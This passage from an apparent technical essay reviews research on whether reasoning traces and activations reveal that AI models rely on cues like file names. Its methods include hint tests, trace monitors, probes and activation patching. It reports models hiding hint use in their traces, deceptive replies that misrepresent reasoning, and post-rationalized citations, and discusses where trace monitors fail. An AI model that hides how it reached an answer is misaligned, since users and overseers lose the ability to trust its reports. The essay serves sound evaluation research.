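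Young did not correct his rates for chance. His sixth kind of hint, which moved the target option to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in 5,976 attempts. If 186 of the switches in each row of the table were also unrelated to the hint, and none of those traces acknowledged it, Claude estimates that the corrected acknowledgment rate would be about 80% for metadata instead of 70%, and 50% for the supposed earlier answer instead of 36%. These estimates are rough because the new order may itself have influenced some answers.

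Users who see only the final reply learn much less than those who can also read the reasoning trace. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to "select exactly one answer", and a one-line reply has little room for an explanation.

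Unlike Young's hints, file names are usually right. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same is true of documents, the model's written reasoning will be least informative when the file name is accurate. A wrong answer is also least likely to expose the model's reliance on the file name in those cases.

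### Why a trace may omit a cue

When a model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, the hint may have played no part. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 GPQA questions twice, without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second attempt had included a hint at the right answer, a test that didn't correct for chance would have counted all 16 as influenced by the hint. Anthropic's correction for chance doesn't fully solve the problem, because it assumes the model guesses evenly among all the options, and a model that has ruled out two will guess only between the remaining ones.

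To avoid lucky guesses, METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers and no multiple-choice options. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts when given no clue, so a correct answer with the clue almost certainly came from it.

Some cues, such as "answer: A", are also too simple to need written reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that statements in a trace generally serve a purpose, and mentioning a cue may not help the model reach its answer. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required arithmetic or solving a puzzle. It examined 21,272 traces in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. Only three plausibly left out both the reasoning steps and any mention of the clue.

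That result doesn't help much with file names, because a model can use the word "decline" without working anything out. METR makes a similar exception for simple behaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a résumé, which may leave no sign in the trace. A less direct cue would be easier to spot. For example, if a model inferred a fall in revenue from the timing of a company's announcements, the trace would probably show the inference.

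METR also tested whether a reader could detect that a model had used a clue its trace did not mention. METR gave OpenAI's o3 each problem and trace, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the cases in which the model used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it did not. It did almost as well with the simplest clues.

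This kind of monitoring is probably harder when the model answers questions about documents. A real solution to a difficult mathematics problem takes many steps, so a trace without them is suspicious. Finding one revenue figure takes few steps, so a model that reads the figure and one that guesses it may produce similar traces. METR also cautions that its instructions to use the clues left unusual signs in the traces, which probably made detection easier. Even with the same accuracy, a monitor would raise many false alarms if reliance on cues were rare. If 5% of answers came from a cue, only about 58% of the answers it flagged would have come from one.

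### Incomplete traces

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can be incomplete without misrepresenting how the model reached its answer, because it compresses a complicated computation into a few sentences. They tested three small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, using hints given as a professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares marking the suggested answer. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces failed to acknowledge the hint, and nearly all failed to do so when it was given as metadata or black squares.

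They then generated 128 traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 traces would acknowledge the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's opinion, the estimate reached almost 90%. They take the increase as a sign that many omissions reflect incompleteness. But a model that acknowledged the hint in only 13% of its traces would also reach about 89%, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A user who read one trace from that model would usually find no mention of the hint.

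Extra traces hardly helped with metadata. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, unlike metadata or black squares. By Claude's judgment, the larger models in Young's study acknowledged metadata more often than the professor's opinion, so the pattern does not hold for all models. A tester therefore has to use file names as the cue to find out whether traces reveal their use.

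Zaman and Srivastava also took traces that did not mention the hint and replaced them with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those traces had contributed to the answers even though they left out the hint. In a further analysis, they found that part of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. Similarly, if a file name led a model to quote only the signs of weakness in the revenue report, those quotations would contribute to the answer even if the trace never mentioned the file name.

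### Monitoring real conversations

The GPT-5 system card describes how OpenAI used reasoning traces to look for deception, which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. In a large set of conversations representative of real use, an automatic monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. On a separate internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the flagged responses were deceptive and that the monitor caught 84% of all deceptive responses.

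If the monitor's 81% precision and 84% recall held in real use, the true rates of deception would be about 4.6% and 2.0% (the flagged share × 0.81/0.84). But precision depends on how common deception is, and the internal dataset may have contained a different share of deceptive responses than real use does. If the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, nearly half of the 2.1% flagged for gpt-5-thinking would be false alarms, and its true rate would be about 1.3%.

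A monitor like this could catch a system that writes "the PDF contains no text" in its trace and "according to the report" in its reply. It would probably miss a system whose trace describes the missing pages as if it had read them, as models do when they reason fluently about images they were not given. The share of responses it flags therefore cannot be used to estimate how common proxy substitution is.

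OpenAI found deception more common in gpt-5-thinking than in o3 in only one of the categories it measured. In those cases, the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required citations. OpenAI adds that there was often nothing relevant to cite.

### Hints that affect the reasoning but not the answer

A trace can also reveal the use of a cue that had no visible effect on the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5 Thinking read another model's traces and tried to infer properties of its behaviour. In one group of tests, called Memory, GPT-5 Thinking seemed to raise many false alarms about GPT-5.4. OpenAI inspected these cases and found that many of the traces explicitly mentioned the hint and appeared to use it. These cases had counted as false alarms because a separate grader judged that the hint had not biased the final answer.

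The same could happen in a cue test on the revenue file. The model might begin its trace with "The file name mentions a decline, so I'll look for a fall," then find the drop from $4,000 million to $3,800 million and report it correctly. It would give the same answer if the file had a neutral name, so a test that scored only answers would show no effect from the name. In a longer report, the same habit could lead the model to stop at the first sentence about a decline. A tester who read the trace would know to try harder files.

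OpenAI notes that the hint's effect on the answer was often subtle, so the grader may have missed some changes. OpenAI also could not rule out that GPT-5.4 had overstated its use of the hint. It plans to leave the Memory tests out of future system cards until it improves the grading.

The card also provides some evidence that most omissions in long traces are probably not deliberate concealment. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 instructions about its traces, such as to avoid certain words, and the model followed them in only 0.3% of traces that were 10,000 characters long. Shorter traces are easier to control.

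### How much a mention or an omission is worth

The value of a trace depends on how reliably the model acknowledges the cue. Suppose the file name determines half of a system's answers, and the model wrongly cites the name as its reason in 5% of the traces for the other half. The table shows the probability that the name determined an answer, given what the trace contains.

| How often the trace credits the name when the name determined the answer | Probability if the trace credits the name | Probability if it does not |
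|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83% | 44% |
| 70% | 93% | 24% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |

The first column roughly matches the rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for metadata hints in Young's study, and for the best of the 12 models in that study. In every row, a trace that mentions the cue is good evidence that the model relied on it. An omission barely changes the initial 50% probability of reliance in the first row, and is strong evidence against reliance only in the last. A tester can measure the rate for a particular system by giving files misleading names, selecting the answers that follow the name, and counting how many of their traces mention it.

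Vivid descriptions are weak evidence that the model read the material. A model could write "The table shows a steep drop in the third quarter" from the file name alone. Correct figures that are not in the file name are better evidence, but only a replacement test can show that the answer depends on them.

In a replacement test, the trace can help explain a wrong answer. Suppose the edited report shows a rise and the model answers "fell". If the trace mentions the rise and includes doubts about it, this suggests that the model discounted the report. If the trace never mentions the new figures, the model may have overlooked them or read and ignored them, and its internal activations may help to tell which.

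## Looking inside the model for the source of an answer

Even if a model's written reasoning never mentions the file name, its activations may show whether the name affected the answer. Activations are the numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing the next word. The model splits the prompt into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one, which it updates layer by layer (Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers). In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, and the weights add up to 1. A feed-forward network then works on each token separately, combining and refining what the heads have gathered, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The heads and the network both add their output to the token's list, a running total called the residual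 stream.

Outsiders cannot read the activations of most commercial models, so the studies below used open ones, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Why attention is weak evidence

A tester can't tell from attention weights alone whether the model took "fell" from the revenue table, because a head's output also depends on the content it takes from each token. Suppose a head gives the table a weight of 0.9 and the file name a weight of 0.1. Before weighting, the table's content would add 0.1 to the score for "fell" and the file name's content would add 5. After weighting, the table adds 0.09 and the file name adds 0.5, over five times as much.

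*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtiba and colleagues, 2025) lists further problems. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt, which obscures their weights on the other tokens. Information from different tokens also mixes as it passes through the layers. By the middle layers, the activations at the table's tokens may contain information from the file name, so attention to the table could carry the file name's influence.

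*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the attention models gave to the part of an image that people had marked as containing the evidence with the attention they gave to the rest. In the deeper layers, the evidence received much more, even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often perceived the evidence but failed to use it. That goes a little further than attention can show, since a head can give most of its attention to a blurred digit and still pass on the wrong number. Their next experiment, which gives better evidence, used the attention maps to highlight the same regions in the image before asking again. Accuracy improved consistently in four families of models, so the models had apparently been getting less from those regions than they could.

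In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention fell on the right details in altered pictures, such as animals with three legs. Classifiers trained on the output of models' image encoders could also recover the correct information. Yet the models failed to count the altered features correctly, which suggests that they had the information but answered from prior knowledge.

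### Mirage Probes

A classifier of this kind is called a probe. The simplest version multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. *Mirage Probes* uses them to look for signs that a model is answering as if it had no image, even though it has one. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question with the image and again without it.
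2. Label the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies give the same answer and their text similarity is above 0.7.
3. Find two paraphrases of the same question, about the same image, where one produced a mirage-like reply and the other did not.
4. Train a probe to tell the two apart from the activations.

The researchers probed the residual stream, the outputs of the feed-forward networks, the individual attention heads and the combined attention output of each layer. They used Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen model, with three of the benchmarks Asadi and colleagues had used to measure accuracy without images. On the paired VQA-RAD data for Ovis, a logistic regression on the residual stream reached 75.0%, where guessing would give 50%. A "difference probe", which receives the activations with the image minus those without it, reached 97.4%.

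The table shows results for attention outputs, again with paired training data. The word baseline is a classifier given only the words and two-word phrases in the reply.

| Model and benchmark | Paired examples | Word baseline | Logistic regression | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 98 | 61.9% | 74.7% | 87.7% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 48 | 57.7% | 68.0% | 91.3% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 18 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 71.7% |
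| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 222 | 59.1% | 81.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 314 | 54.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 202 | 45.5% | 69.3% | 83.3% |

Pairing the questions was worthwhile because a probe trained on unpaired examples could score well by picking up the topic or style of a reply. When the researchers trained on unpaired examples from all three benchmarks, the word baseline scored 72.8% for Qwen and the logistic regression only 61.5%. With pairs, the word baseline scored 52.2% and the logistic regression 64.3%.

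The researchers say that the probes beat the word baseline for every model, benchmark and site, but their own figures show the MedXpertQA probe scoring 63.3% on the feed-forward outputs of Ovis, below the baseline's 66.7%. With only 18 training examples, neither figure is reliable. The attention results are for the head and layer with the highest test accuracy, so luck may inflate them. The best of 500 useless probes tested on 100 examples would score about 65% by chance. The researchers averaged over several splits of the data, which reduces this effect but may not remove it.

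The difference probe needs two runs of one question, with and without the image, but not both paraphrases. It can therefore judge a single answer if the tester can repeat the question without the image. But its 97.4% score is less impressive than it looks, because the label comes from comparing the same two runs. Two nearly identical replies will tend to have similar activations, and a tester could measure how similar the replies are from their text, without a probe. The ordinary logistic regression is a fairer test of whether the run with the image contains a sign of mirage reasoning, and it is much less accurate.

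The labels used for both kinds of probe can also be wrong, because a model that gives the same reply with and without a scan may still have used the scan. A probe that reproduced the labels perfectly would make the same errors.

The researchers also did not change any activations to see whether the answers changed, and they describe their central claim as correlational. A probe can find information that the model never uses. For instance, it might detect from the activations that a file name contains "decline", even if the model takes every answer from the table.

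The study proposes two kinds of mirage reasoning. In one, the model ignores the image and answers from the text ("textual biases"). In the other, it constructs an imaginary image internally and answers from it ("spurious images"). The researchers suspect that VQA-RAD mostly produces the second kind and that the other two benchmarks produce a mixture, which would explain why mirage-like replies were easier to detect on VQA-RAD.

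They offer this as a hypothesis, and some of their results don't fit it well. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like replies needed the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. If the mixture were the problem, probes trained only on the questions that need the image should have been more accurate on those two benchmarks, but they scored only about 58%. The researchers respond that a model may be able to answer from the text when a person could not.

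They therefore measured how much the question alone raised the log probability of the right answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average increase was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, which supports the idea that VQA-RAD questions reveal less about their answers. But if textual bias caused many of the mirage-like replies on MMMU-Pro, those replies should be more common where the question text helps most, and the correlation between the two was −0.23. VQA-RAD may be easier for a simpler reason, such as its narrow range of subjects.

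### Activation patching on the revenue file

Activation patching tests causes directly by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose that the body of the report shows a 5% fall, and that the model answers "fell" when the file name contains "decline" but "rose" when it contains "growth". The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model with the truthful name and save its activations.
2. Run it with the misleading name and the same body.
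3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer replace the activations at the name's tokens with the saved ones. The later layers then run as usual.
4. Do the same at the body's tokens, and repeat for other positions and layers.

The two names should have the same number of tokens, so that the positions match. Let *D* be the model's score for "fell" minus its score for "rose". The effect of a copy is then

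share restored = (*D* after the copy − *D* with the misleading name) / (*D* with the truthful name − *D* with the misleading name).

If *D* is 4 with the truthful name and −1 with the misleading one, a copy that brings it to 3.5 restores 4.5/5, or 90%, of the difference. Here are some invented results:

| Tokens that receive the copy | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name | 90% | 20% | 0% |
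| Body | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Last token before the answer | 0% | 25% | 95% |

The body is the same in both runs, so its activations can differ only because the name affected them. The 60% therefore means that much of the name's influence had moved to the body's tokens by the middle layers, not that the body supplied most of the answer. To test the body itself, the tester needs two runs with the same name and different revenue figures. Putting the file name after the body also helps separate the name's influence from the body's, because each token receives information only from earlier ones, but the prompt then no longer matches the one the product uses.

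Copying the name's activations before the first layer is the same as changing the name, so it repeats an ordinary cue test. Copying activations at later layers adds to that test by showing the route the name's influence takes to the answer.

The results are harder to interpret when the name and body carry the same information, as when both indicate a fall in one run and a rise in the other. The table shows what happens at an early layer in this case for the four kinds of system described in the section on hard cases.

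| How the system answers | Copy "fall" name into rise run | Copy "fall" body into rise run | Copy "rise" name into fall run | Copy "rise" body into fall run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the body | rose | fell | fell | rose |
| Follows the name | fell | rose | rose | fell |
| Reports a fall if either says so | fell | fell | fell | fell |
| Reports a fall only if both say so | rose | rose | rose | rose |

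If the system needs only one of the two sources, copying either one from the rise run into the fall run makes it look irrelevant, because the other source still produces "fell". Copying in the opposite direction shows that either is enough. The pattern is reversed if the system needs both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same problem using logic gates, where copying in each direction finds all the components of one kind of gate but misses some of the other. A tester therefore has to copy in both directions.

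### Patching a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, applied activation patching to citations in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model a question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and a one-sentence document. In one run the document contained the answer, and in the other it was an unrelated sentence of the same form. The instructions told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. The researchers then measured which activations made the model start a citation after its answer instead of ending the sentence.

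Copying activations at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The activation at that word apparently carried information about whether the document had also mentioned Uganda. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites the document depends largely on matching names, and that this process can run separately from producing the answer.

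This conclusion is less surprising because the unrelated document was about a different subject, so the model could tell the two apart by matching the name alone. A sentence about Uganda that does not mention its capital would be a better test. If the model still cited it for "Kampala", that would show it relies on the name even when the document lacks the answer.

Citing was easy to disrupt and hard to induce, as it would be if it required several conditions to hold at once. Corrupting a single attention head removed over 60% of the effect in some cases, while restoring one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. When van Dort and Heuss applied a 20% amplification to the components they had found, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out. Across the full set of questions, amplification also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents. On questions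 that required several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components seem to have more control over how readily the model cites than over whether its citations are faithful.

### Heads for context and heads for memory

Kahardipraja and colleagues looked for attention heads that carry information from the prompt and heads that supply prior knowledge. They asked three models questions with passages altered so that an answer matching the passage had to come from the prompt, and also asked questions with no passage. For each answer, they worked backwards through the layers to estimate how much each head had contributed. They then ranked the heads by how much more they contributed with a passage than without one, and called the top 100 "in-context heads" and the bottom 100 "parametric heads".

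They then switched heads off in Llama-3.1-8B and measured recall, a measure of how much of the expected answer appears in the reply. Removing 20 of the heads expected to matter lowered recall by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting, and removing 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. Removing random heads had almost no effect. The researchers had chosen the heads using the NQ-Swap dataset, but recall also fell on a second dataset, TriviaQA. Removing 20 in-context heads lowered recall about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by their attention weights, which is further evidence that attention is a poor guide to influence.

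The parametric and in-context heads were not fully independent. Removing parametric heads slightly improved answers from altered passages, as expected if prior knowledge had been competing with the text. Removing in-context heads also hurt answers to questions with no passage, probably because these heads help process the question.

Different methods pick out different heads. *Retrieval heads* copy words from the prompt into the answer, and researchers find them by hiding a fact in a long, irrelevant text and asking for it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) warns that this method may miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason, and that the heads it finds carry over poorly between subjects. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identified "contextual heads", which control a model's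 overall attention to the relevant text. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 5 of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. The broad division between context and memory seems more robust. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all but one of the models it tested, including some with other architectures, used different heads for tasks that rely on context and tasks that rely on memory.

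However, that division does not separate required material from cues. The file name and the body are both in the prompt, so a model that copies "decline" from the name is using context. Switching off its in-context heads would change the answer, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the answer came from the body of the report.

### Detectors of context and memory

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. They first tested which names each of three models could recall without help. If a model knew a name, they removed it from a Wikipedia passage and had the model complete a sentence that required it, so the name had to come from memory. If the model didn't know the name, they left it in the passage. This gave them reliable labels without making the passage contradict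 the model's memory.

The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right, averaged here over the two sources. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some of the result but not most of it.

The probes also worked on new data, with some loss of accuracy. They were right 92% to 99.6% of the time on two other sets of questions, one answerable from passages and one with no passages. When the passage contradicted the model's knowledge, their F1 score was 0.77 to 0.81, higher than the 0.64 to 0.76 of a probe that Tighidet et al. (2024) trained on such conflicts.

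Two further tests are more relevant to proxy substitution. In one, Brink and colleagues gave models questions they could answer from memory and added passages that contained the words of the answer in an unrelated context. The simple probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe scored 0.541, close to chance. An informative file name is a similar decoy, because it puts the answer in the prompt but outside the material the model is supposed to use.

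When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models prefer the passage when they have both. They may be right, but these cases have no labels showing which source the model used, so the figure can't confirm that the probe was correct. One way to check would be to replace the fact in the passage and ask the model again.

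To detect reliance on file names, a developer could train a probe on files about invented companies, some with the answer only in the file name and others with it only in the body. The developer would then have to test the probe on files with the answer in both places, since that is the usual case. Each model needs its own probe, and retraining the model often means retraining the probe.

### Detectors of false citations

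*ReDeEP* (2024), an early detector for retrieval-augmented generation, combined a score for the use of external context with one for the use of prior knowledge, on the theory that errors arise when a model relies too little on context and too much on prior knowledge. It beat the alternatives on two datasets. According to *SEReDeEP* (2025), the context score starts from the tokens with the highest attention, so it could inherit the weaknesses of attention.

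Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, tested their own version of ReDeEP's scores on a harder task, finding false citations in long reports based on up to 15 documents. With logistic regression, this version reached an AUC of 0.668 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters but only 0.536 for one with 8 billion, barely better than chance. FACTUM, which measures each pathway more directly and adds a score for how the two interact, reached 0.715 and 0.737 for the two models. Perplexity, a simple measure of how low a probability the model gave its own words, reached 0.638 and 0.670.

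Even a score of 0.737 is too low to justify rejecting citations automatically. The larger model produced 107 false citations and 465 correct ones. With its average precision (33.4%) and recall (68.8%), FACTUM would catch about 74 of the false citations and wrongly flag about 147 of the correct ones.

Dassen and colleagues also found that the feed-forward networks, which they treat as the source of prior knowledge, changed the residual stream more when citations were correct. This conflicts with ReDeEP's theory. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge corroborates the document, but the model may instead be post-rationalizing, which means answering from prior knowledge and then adding a citation. The study's labels don't distinguish these cases because they record only whether the cited document supports the claim. A detector trained on these labels would learn to accept a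 post-rationalized citation whenever the document supported the claim.

### Saliency maps and unsuspected cues

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output. Such maps revealed the source tag in the horse photographs, but that tag was visible and always in the same corner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models that demonstrably relied on planted cues, then tested whether saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal a cue to someone who didn't already suspect it. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues with no clear location, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also wrongly suggested that models relied on cues they did not use.

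A map could highlight a file name, but a report's length has no single location in the text to highlight. A tester who had not thought of length might see highlights on ordinary sentences and wrongly conclude that the model had used their content.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues after all. It evaluates these methods by comparing models that rely on a cue with models that do not. Researchers can train both kinds, but an auditor with only one finished system usually has no model of the second kind to compare it with.
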